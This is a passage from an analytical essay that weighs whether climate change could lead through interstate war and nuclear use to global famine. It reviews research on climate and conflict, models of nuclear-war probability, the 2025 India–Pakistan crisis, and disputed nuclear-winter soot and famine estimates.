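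In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues published a survey of experts that included two of the rival researchers, Burke and Buhaug. Most of the experts thought that climate had influenced around 10% of the risk of civil conflict so far, and hardly any ranked it first among the causes. They gave more weight to poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent fighting. If countries became no richer or better governed, most expected a negligible or moderate increase in conflict at 2 °C and a moderate one at 4 °C. The survey collected judgements rather than new data, but it drew them from people who had disagreed in print for a decade.

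The IPCC similarly concluded in 2022 that climate contributes to armed conflict within countries, mainly through its effects on farm incomes and food prices, but that its influence is small compared with that of social and economic causes. Frank Witmer and colleagues projected political violence in sub-Saharan Africa to 2065 and found that bad government had about twenty times the effect of higher temperatures.

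### From civil war to war between states

The cascade argument depends on climate disruption leading to wars between states, and there is very little evidence that it does. The IPCC reported in 2022 that researchers had observed little sign of climate causing violence between countries. This is partly because wars between states have been rare since 1945, and a real effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

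Older history offers more wars to study, but it links war to cold rather than warming. David Zhang and colleagues found that before industrialisation, wars and falls in population clustered in cold periods, when harvests failed, and that warm periods were mostly calmer. Richard Tol and Sebastian Wagner found that in Europe the connection faded as farming improved. This history supports the idea that hunger can lead to war, but it gives little reason to expect the same pattern in a richer, warmer world.

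Aaron Wolf and colleagues found no formal war over water in records from 1948 to 2000, though a popular worry is that climate change will lead countries to fight over rivers. The only such war they knew of took place 4,500 years ago, between two cities in what is now southern Iraq. States signed more than 3,600 treaties about water between 805 and 1984. An Israeli military analyst told Wolf that countries avoid water wars because a week's fighting would cost as much as building five desalination plants. A country too poor to build the plants might reason differently, but it would also struggle to pay for a war.

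Economic hardship does not seem to start wars reliably either. William Thompson compared business cycles with the outbreak of wars from 1792 to 1973 and found no connection. Joshua Goldstein, who studied wars back to 1495, found that the worst ones tended to come during booms, perhaps because governments could then afford them.

The best-supported of the proposed routes is through civil war. Crop failure impoverishes a farming region, which leads to rebellion and then to trouble with neighbouring states. Rebels may shelter across a border, refugees may cross it, or a neighbour may send in troops to help one side. Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz found in 2008 that a civil war in one of two countries makes a military dispute between them 50% to 80% more likely. Salehyan separately estimated that two neighbours at peace, neither of them a democracy, have about a 1.2% chance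 of a dispute each year, and that 100,000 refugees crossing from one to the other add about one percentage point. One of his examples is Rwanda's invasion of Zaire in 1996.

These findings are limited because a "military dispute" in this research includes threats and shows of force, and most disputes stop well short of war. The refugee route is also weaker for climate disasters than it looks, because people who flee floods and droughts mostly stay in their own country and go home when they can.

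A rough calculation shows that even a large effect of warming on civil war can have only a small effect on disputes between states. Halstead works out that the economists' estimate, taken at face value, would mean about 50% more civil conflict in South Asia at 2 °C and about 100% more at 4 °C. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that one of two neighbours is in a civil war, and that a dispute between them is 65% more likely in those years. If warming raises that 10% to 15%, disputes between the two become only about 3% more common, because most disputes happen in years with no civil war. If warming doubles it to 20%, and civil war makes a dispute 80% more likely, the increase is still only about 7%. The 10% is invented, and the calculation leaves out any other route from climate to war.

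People most often cite Syria as an example of how climate disruption could lead to war and then nuclear use. A severe drought preceded the 2011 uprising, which became a civil war in which the United States and Russia gave military support to opposing sides. American commandos once destroyed a force of Russian mercenaries, though Halstead thinks the risk of open war between the two powers stayed small throughout. It is unresolved whether the drought mattered much, and critics point to government policy and to migration that had begun before it. Syria is therefore evidence that a civil war can bring nuclear-armed states into close contact, but only weak evidence that climate change can start a civil war.

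### Objections to the link, and the replies

Halstead mainly objects that wars between great powers have other causes. Historians and political scientists point to old rivalries, disputed territory, leaders who misjudge their opponents, and rising powers that threaten to overtake established ones. Halstead finds it hard to see what climate change has to do with a war over Taiwan or a war between Russia and NATO. He considers climate change more relevant to India and Pakistan, which the next section covers, but thinks it is a minor influence even there.

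Defenders of the premise can accept all of this, because their argument requires only that climate change makes existing rivalries more dangerous. But if a rivalry accounts for most of the risk of war, climate change adds only a limited amount, and it may be easier to reduce the danger by addressing the rivalry itself.

Halstead also argues that large indirect effects usually come with large direct ones. Economic models that add up climate damage sector by sector suggest that 4 °C of warming would do harm equivalent to losing about 5% of world income. He expects average incomes to grow several-fold over the same century. He cites another estimate that charging a proper price for water would raise world income by about 6%. By these estimates, governments' failure to do so costs about as much as 4 °C of warming, yet hardly anyone considers it a likely cause of a world war.

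The 5% figure is open to dispute. Halstead concedes that the models leave out tipping points, effects on long-run growth, and conflict. Other economists extrapolate from how past weather has affected national income and get losses of around 25% at 4 °C, though Halstead thinks their methods are worse. A world average is also a poor guide to losses in a country where half the workers are farmers.

The rule does not always hold for triggers either. The assassination at Sarajevo in June 1914 killed two people, and a world war began within weeks. The war followed because the great powers were already armed, allied and suspicious of each other, which brings the argument back to Halstead's first objection. A drought could plausibly play the same part, but so could many other events, and one of them may set off a crisis that is ready to break out even if the drought never comes.

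A further reply is that the evidence comes from a period of little warming. Global temperatures have risen by about 0.8 °C since 1980, the period that most of the conflict studies cover, and those studies measure the effects of hot years, not lasting warming. Farmers may suffer less than the studies suggest if they adjust to permanent heat, or more if they run through their savings and groundwater. Kemp and colleagues add that the IPCC's reports give too little attention to warming of 3 °C or more, given its likelihood. The small effects found so far are therefore reasonable evidence about 2 °C of warming but poor evidence about 4 °C.

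Baum (2024) argues in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that such ignorance should make people more worried, because a wider spread of possible outcomes puts more of them beyond the threshold of catastrophe. Suppose the expected harm from some event is 4 on a scale where 10 marks a global catastrophe, and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. The chance of reaching 10 is about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1, but about 2% if it is 3. Baum also thinks that much of the uncertainty about climate change concerns complicated interactions at moderate levels of warming, so a lower forecast for 2100 reduces the danger less than it seems to.

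Baum's reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how wide the spread of possible effects is, and a wide spread also allows for milder effects, including none at all. The reasoning is useful in practice because it discourages people from relying on a best guess alone. For example, someone might think that warming will most likely make a war between nuclear-armed states 5% more likely, but that there is a one in ten chance the increase is 50%. The probability-weighted average is 9.5%, nearly double the best guess. In the invented example from the previous section, that would raise the chance of such a war this century from 10% to about 11%, half the increase assumed there.

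## How climate stress could raise the danger of nuclear use

Few people doubt the second premise of the cascade argument, that war between states can lead to nuclear use. It is less clear whether climate stress would make nuclear use more likely. It could do so without starting any wars, because a government might handle an existing confrontation worse after two failed harvests. The weak evidence that climate change causes wars therefore doesn't rule out an effect on nuclear risk.

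### The routes to nuclear war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin. It defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, so a terrorist bomb or an accident matters in the model only if some government responds with a nuclear attack.

On six of the routes, a government uses nuclear weapons first, knowing that nobody has used them against it. It may be fighting a conventional war, backing one side in another war, or facing a crisis short of war. Each of these situations can escalate with or without leaders intending it.

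The United States took the first of these routes in 1945, when it deliberately escalated an ongoing war by bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since then, governments have threatened to use nuclear weapons but have not done so. During a standoff with India in 2002, several Pakistani officials warned that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if its existence were in danger.

Unwanted escalation can happen when one side's conventional forces endanger the other side's nuclear forces. If NATO had fought the Soviet Union, NATO ships and aircraft hunting submarines in the Norwegian and Barents Seas might have threatened the Soviet nuclear forces on the Kola Peninsula. Soviet leaders might then have wanted to use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

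Pre-emption, a first strike aimed at the other side's weapons, is not a separate route in the model, but it could happen in a war or a crisis. In 1961, when the Soviet Union demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, American commanders thought they could not defend the city with conventional weapons alone. Officials drew up a plan to hit 1,077 targets and destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate. President Kennedy considered a first strike, but instead had an official give a speech revealing how much larger the American arsenal was than the Soviet one.

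On the other eight routes, a government wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and fires back. Four of these start with a real explosion that no government ordered, such as an accident or the detonation of a stolen weapon. Loss of control over weapons could cause such an explosion. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the "nuclear briefcase" that gave Mikhail Gorbachev control of the Soviet arsenal stopped working, and control may have passed to the chief of the general staff.

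The last four routes are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event, a human error or a technical fault. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators.

Baum and colleagues point out that 11 of the 14 routes involve a mistake. Deterrence works by making leaders fear retaliation, which does little to restrain a leader who thinks enemy missiles are already in the air.

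### Sixty incidents and the probability of nuclear war

The same paper lists 60 incidents between 1945 and 2018 that might have led to nuclear war, including the Second World War, which did become nuclear. Twenty-nine involve deliberate escalation and 15 are false alarms. Baum and colleagues found no incidents for two of the routes, unwanted escalation of a proxy war and an accidental explosion on foreign soil. The list probably includes too many American cases, because the United States has been more open about its mistakes than other nuclear powers.

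Baum and colleagues do not estimate a probability from the list, because that would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about this. According to one account of the Cuban missile crisis, the officer Vasili Arkhipov stopped a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo, but the submarine's communications officer later said that the crew had never been close to firing it. Other incidents on the list are much less alarming. In 1982, for example, Britain sent nuclear depth charges towards the Falklands because unloading them would have delayed the fleet.

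The record can establish little about how likely such incidents are to end in nuclear war. Leaving out the Second World War, suppose each of the other 59 incidents had the same chance of doing so. If that chance had been one in ten, the world would have avoided nuclear war in all 59 only about once in 500 tries, so one in ten is hard to believe. If it had been one in a hundred, the world would have avoided nuclear war 55% of the time, and if one in a thousand, 94% of the time. The record is little help in choosing between those last two, although one is ten times the other. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if one of the incidents had ended in a war that killed nearly everyone, hardly anyone would be left to compile the list.

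Others have given numbers. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50%, equivalent to a constant risk of roughly 1% a year. Martin Hellman's 2008 calculation, described by Baum and colleagues, covers only a Russian–American crisis like the Cuban one. He estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them lead to one. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and a 10% to 50% chance that this becomes a full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% risk of full-scale war a year. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two probabilities, for which there is no historical record.

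### Where climate stress could enter

Baum and colleagues write the yearly rate of nuclear war as a sum with two parts, one for each group of routes:

*N* = *T* × *p* + *A* × *q*.

*T* is the yearly rate of wars and crises that could provoke a first strike, and *p* is the chance that one of them does. *A* is the yearly rate at which governments wrongly believe they are under nuclear attack, and *q* is the chance that a government acts on that belief. Baum and colleagues argue that international tension raises all four quantities.

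If climate stress increases tension, it therefore counts twice in each part of the sum. A 10% increase in all four quantities would raise *N* by 21%. A 3% increase, the smaller of the two earlier estimates of extra disputes between neighbours caused by civil war, would raise it by about 6%. Multiplying roughly doubles a small effect, but it stays small.

The case for a larger *T* rests on the weak link between climate and war. A larger *p* is plausible, because leaders who face bread riots at home may find it harder to back down abroad. Weak government could also make it more likely that someone steals a weapon or fires one without orders. One reassuring precedent is the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of warheads and went through economic collapse, a coup attempt and dissolution without anyone setting off a nuclear weapon.

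False alarms could be more dangerous when tension is high. In 1960 a new American radar system in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York at the time. In a crisis they would not have had that reassurance. Four of the 60 incidents happened within four days in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, though historians have also searched that crisis unusually hard for such incidents. Climate change would not make radar errors like the one in Greenland more common, but by raising tension it could make officers readier to believe them.

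Climate change could also give states new things to fight over, such as shrinking rivers or solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If one country did this and the monsoon failed in another, the second might blame the first, and neither could easily prove its case. No government has tried solar geoengineering on a large scale, so this danger is hypothetical.

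In 2021 the researchers who proposed "global systems death spirals" wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had rigorously assessed how climate change affects the risk of nuclear war. That still appears to be true in late 2026. Baum and colleagues' model is the obvious starting point, but it does not include climate, and they left the effect of tension for others to quantify. They list 60 incidents and do not name a drought, a failed harvest or a dispute over water as a cause of any of them. This is only weak evidence against a link, since they were not looking for one and most of the incidents happened when the world had warmed very little.

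### India and Pakistan in 2025

Among nuclear-armed rivals, India and Pakistan probably offer the strongest case for a climate link. Much of Pakistan's farming depends on rivers that reach it through India or Indian-held Kashmir, and the two countries have fought over Kashmir repeatedly. Four of the 60 incidents involved the two countries, in 1971, 1990, 1999 and 2002, though the nuclear forces involved in 1971 were American and Soviet.

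The Indus Waters Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1960, was in force through all four. It gave Pakistan the three western rivers, with roughly 80% of the basin's water (King's Global Affairs, 2026, *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance*). India got the three eastern rivers, plus limited rights to irrigate, store water and generate power on the western ones. On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India put the treaty "in abeyance", a status the treaty does not mention. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its share of the water as an act of war.

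India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

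The crisis began with a terrorist attack, and India suspended the treaty to punish Pakistan for it. More than a year later, IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) quotes an Indian spokesman repeating that the suspension will last until Pakistan stops cross-border terrorism. India would very probably have struck in May even if it had not suspended the treaty, since it struck after militant attacks in 2016 and 2019 with the treaty in force.

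The suspension also did not give India much more water, because India can use little more of the western rivers without building reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). According to Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026), large-scale storage or diversion is years away.

Climate policy may have played a small part earlier on. India had been unhappy with the treaty for years, and when it formally asked for revisions in 2024, its reasons included population growth and its need for clean energy, as well as terrorism. But the clean energy issue concerns India's plans for hydropower, and no drought pushed the two countries towards war. The 2025 crisis therefore fits Halstead's view that climate change is a minor influence on this rivalry.

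The suspension could matter more in a future drought. The treaty obliges the two countries to exchange data on river flows and lets each inspect the other's works. If the Chenab, one of the western rivers, ran low in a dry spring after India had built more storage, Pakistani engineers would need Indian records to work out how much of the shortfall was due to the weather. Without those records, Pakistan could mistake the effects of drought for a deliberate diversion, which its government has said it would regard as an act of war.

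India is already going ahead with a tunnel to link the Chenab to the Beas, an eastern river, and has rejected a ruling by an international Court of Arbitration as "null and void". But water shortages develop over weeks or months, which leaves far more time for diplomacy than a missile warning does. The two governments could also remove much of the danger by sharing data again, even if they agreed on nothing else.

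The fighting in May is better evidence for the premise itself. Two nuclear-armed states attacked each other directly, and one struck bases that may have been part of the other's nuclear force, which could start an unwanted escalation. Their restraint is encouraging, but it barely helps distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance of nuclear use per crisis from a one-in-a-thousand chance, because a single crisis would very probably end without nuclear use in either case.

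### The larger arsenals

The world has some 9,745 usable nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI (2026). Russia has 4,400 and the United States 3,700, together about 83% of the total, and China has about 620. India has about 190 and Pakistan about 170, so the rivalry with the clearest link to climate involves less than 4% of these warheads.

Climate stress is harder to connect to the American rivalries with Russia and China. The disputes that could lead to war concern Ukraine, NATO and Taiwan. All three powers grow most of their own staple grain, and the United States shares no river with either rival. Climate change could still add friction by melting Arctic ice, which opens more sea to ships near Russia's northern bases, or by contributing to civil wars that draw in outside powers. But each would be only one more source of friction in rivalries that already have many.

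The danger of nuclear use has grown for reasons that have little to do with the climate. SIPRI counts six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024. Four of the six involved at least one nuclear-armed state, and six of the world's nine nuclear powers took part in the fighting. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones smuggled into the country, reportedly damaging about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but a similar attack by a nuclear-armed enemy could look like the start of a disarming strike. SIPRI also warns about missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, because a country under attack may not know which kind is coming.

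The world's total of about 12,187 warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, but even if it had 1,000 warheads by 2030, that would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on missiles at high alert, the state in which false alarms are most dangerous.

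New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. That left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

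The treaty also required each side to be open about its forces. Without it, each government knows less about the other's weapons and may assume the worst in a crisis. In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document, the third review conference in a row to end without one.

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They left out the war in Ukraine, Taiwan, and the frozen conflict in which the United States and Iran are blockading each other around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*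 (2026).

These developments matter here because climate stress, if it works by raising tension, multiplies the existing risk of nuclear war. A 6% relative increase adds about 1 in 10,000 a year if the underlying risk is 0.2% a year, and 6 in 10,000 if it is 1%. A new arms-control treaty that lowered the underlying risk would therefore also reduce the risk that climate change adds.

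## How a nuclear war could cause famine worldwide

Nuclear blasts, fires and fallout kill people mostly in and downwind of the places attacked. The third premise of the cascade argument, that large-scale nuclear use would starve much of the world, therefore depends on an effect that also reaches countries that aren't attacked. The main candidate is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth's surface for years. Scientists first warned of it in the 1980s, and they still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect.

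### From warheads to failed harvests

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, sets out the chain of causes. When a warhead explodes over a city, its flash of heat can ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough fuel and the winds are light, these fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from every side and drives a strong updraught above it.

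The updraught carries soot into the air, and how long it stays there depends mostly on how high it rises. Rain and snow wash soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up and has almost no rain. Sunlight also warms the black soot and the air around it, so the cloud keeps rising, an effect called self-lofting. Winds then spread the soot around the world.

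Soot at that height absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall drops because less water evaporates. Crops grow slowly or fail in the cold and dim light. Grain-exporting countries would probably also restrict exports, as several did in 2008.

The Academies' committee points out that uncertainty builds up along this chain, because each step starts from the doubtful result of the one before.

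### How many people would starve

The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock, Owen Toon and seven colleagues. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of extinction risks, compares the study with the work of its main critics. Xia and colleagues began with six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia and warheads also hit China.

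A climate model calculated the changes in sunlight, temperature and rain. A crop model used those changes to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and Xia and colleagues assumed that harvests of other crops would fall by the average for those four. A fishery model estimated catches at sea.

To estimate deaths from the harvest losses, they assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that all international food trade would stop, and that each country would give people half of the grain it normally feeds to animals. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on about 1,900 kilocalories a day in the second year, and counted everyone else as starving.

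| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by end of year 2 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
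| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the covered countries in 2010. Famine deaths pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe at 16 million tonnes of soot and the 25% threshold at 37 million. In the largest war, hunger kills about fifteen times as many people as the weapons do.

Cropland cools by up to 1.5 °C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8 °C with 150 million. The planet was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age. In the mildest case, food energy from the main crops falls by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the most severe case, it falls by about 90% three to four years after the war. Fish could not make up for the loss, because wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

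A nuclear war can reduce food supplies more in distant countries than in the countries that fight it. If a war between India and Pakistan put 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the cooling would cut food supplies by about 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan, but by 79% in the United States and 89% in Russia. Cold does the most harm at high latitudes, where the growing season is already short. These percentages exclude damage from the bombs themselves.

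The assumption about trade matters most at the low end of the table. With 5 million tonnes of soot and half of animal feed going to people, the world would have 13.5% more food calories than it had in 2010. Xia and colleagues still count 255 million people without food, because they assume no food is traded between countries. They calculate that stopping trade in 2010, without a war, would have left about 5% of people, or some 350 million, without enough. The toll in the first row therefore mostly reflects how many people depend on imports.

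If the world shared its food evenly, everyone could eat normally after the smallest of these wars. Everyone could also survive a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, provided that households wasted nothing and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. Governments have never shared food on that scale, and much of the famine after these wars would come from how people divided the food. After the largest war, which would produce 150 million tonnes of soot, the world would have roughly 650 kilocalories per person per day. Everyone would starve if that food were shared equally, and about a third of people would survive if it went only to as many as it could support.

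The larger Indian–Pakistani war scenarios also look too large for today's arsenals. The 47-million-tonne case has 500 warheads hitting cities, but the two countries have about 360 combined. The case with 2.1 billion deaths requires 250 warheads, nearly 70% of the combined arsenals, all aimed at cities and each almost seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Academies' committee suggests 150 warheads as a plausible baseline for a war between regional powers, and 2,000 for one between major powers. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, 2,000 would produce about 70 million tonnes, less than half the largest amount that Xia and colleagues studied.

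They also left out several effects that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and extra ultraviolet light. They ignored some factors that would make it less severe, namely farmers' ability to switch to hardier crops and the deaths from the war itself, which would leave fewer people to feed. For each amount of soot above 5 million tonnes, they used a single run of one climate model.

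### Whether the soot would rise high enough

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the smallest war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke, and then the climate. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier studies and faded within five years.

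When Reisner and colleagues instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly between 9 and 13 km up, they found much the same climate changes as earlier researchers, which narrows the dispute considerably. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two camps and likewise traces their different conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect in a city.

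Robock, Toon and colleagues replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated a suburb with much less to burn than a dense city, and winds too strong for a firestorm. The simulated air was also dry, whereas in a real plume water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos researchers reported further simulations with a range of fuel loads and stood by their conclusion. They argued that their simulated wind, at 2.4 metres per second, was light enough for a firestorm, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes out early in a fire. They agreed that the effect of cloud formation needs more research. They conceded that their original simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities,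 where most buildings are concrete.

The point about concrete is reasonable for that war. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, but most of its houses were wooden. The point is harder to apply to a war between the United States and Russia, because most of their warheads are far more powerful than 15 kilotons and many American homes have timber frames.

A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), partly reconciles the two sides. If the fires burn 1 gram of material per square centimetre of city, the soot washes out quickly and the global climate hardly changes. If they burn 16 grams, and 100 such fires happen at once, soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the Earth, but for about 4 years instead of the 8 to 15 in earlier studies. A traditional rule of thumb puts the minimum for a firestorm at about 4 grams. Much of the dispute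 is therefore about how much burnable material a modern city contains, and how much of it would burn after the blast had turned buildings into rubble.

Wildfires provide a partial test of the nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, warmed in the sun, rose further and stayed up for months, as the models predict. But those fires put at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table. They are good evidence of how soot behaves once it reaches the stratosphere, but provide little evidence of how much a burning city would send there. The Los Alamos team also cites large forest fires in support of its own view.

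The National Academies' committee did no modelling and did not settle the dispute. It judged that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and people would respond. It also found that researchers know much less about what there is to burn in cities than in the countryside. *COMBUST* (2025) helps with this by mapping the burnable mass of buildings across the mainland United States from 1975 to 2020, but Indian and Pakistani cities contain different buildings.

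A 1990 review by Richard Turco and colleagues estimated that fires from a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would produce 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot. Climate models differ much less on the effects of a very large amount. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated 150 million tonnes in two models, and both showed the planet cooling by more than 8 °C.

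A large enough nuclear war would probably cause a severe famine even if the higher soot estimates are wrong. If only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, the amount would be close to the 16-million-tonne case, in which more than 900 million people starve if trade stops. The same reduction would leave half a million tonnes from the smallest Indian–Pakistani war, which might not cause a global famine. This is a problem for the cascade argument, because a war between India and Pakistan, the rivals with the clearest link to climate stress, is less likely to starve the world than one between the United States and Russia.

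### Research since the Academies' report

Most recent climate studies start with the soot already in the air, so they do not help settle the dispute over fires. The University of Exeter's announcement *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) describes one such simulation. The Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of around 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States, and the effects last about six years. The university calls the war "small-scale", but the underlying paper, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, assumes that it puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Xia and colleagues estimate that this would take 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities.

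Soot also damages the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that 5 million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan would destroy about 12% of the world's ozone, comparable to the loss from 16 million tonnes in a war between the United States and Russia. The smaller war could therefore do more harm than its cooling alone would, although this too depends on the soot reaching the ozone layer.

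Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) got milder cooling from a Canadian climate model in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*. They simulated injecting 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, and more than two-thirds of it disappeared within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies of other wars. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the planet was on average about 0.2 °C cooler with the smallest injection and 0.6 °C cooler with the largest. With the smallest injection, the world was slightly warmer than normal in the first northern summer.

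In a public review of the paper, Robock asked for major revisions and an explanation of why the soot disappeared so much faster than in earlier work. A second, anonymous reviewer doubted the explanation for the summer warming and noted that most of the cases had only three runs each. Cheung and colleagues answered both reviewers in April 2026. Their model represents the stratosphere coarsely and cannot simulate soot particles clumping together, so the result is weak evidence against the older estimates. But it does suggest that the soot's lifetime is less certain than the agreement among earlier studies implied.

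In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against.

The panel has 21 experts and first met in September 2025. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters then that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation (Thailand), *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). None of the famine estimates above amounts to human extinction. The panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026 (Human Rights Now, *Report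 on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference*, 2026), and UNODA scheduled further sessions in Geneva for September.

### Stocks, animal feed and food without sunlight

The death toll also depends on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all the world's food stocks in the first year, but governments could ration them so that some lasted into the second.

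Feeding grain to people instead of animals would help a great deal after the smaller wars. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the United States would have 46% less food than in 2010 if it kept raising livestock as usual. If it gave people half of the feed grain, the loss would be 0.5%. Worldwide, the same change would cut the loss from 24% to 6%. With 150 million tonnes, it would cut the loss only from 81% to 77%, because the feed crops would fail too.

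After the largest wars, people would need food that can be produced with little sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce wrote about this in their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. Denkenberger later helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit whose researchers call such products resilient foods. Examples include seaweed, mushrooms, sugar that converted paper mills could make from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen. Farmers could also build simple greenhouses and move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator.

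Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modelled food supply after a nuclear war that released 150 million tonnes of soot, with and without global food trade. They used linear optimisation, which finds the best possible result within fixed limits, such as how fast factories can expand. They concluded that resilient foods and continued trade could greatly reduce the famine and potentially feed the world's population.

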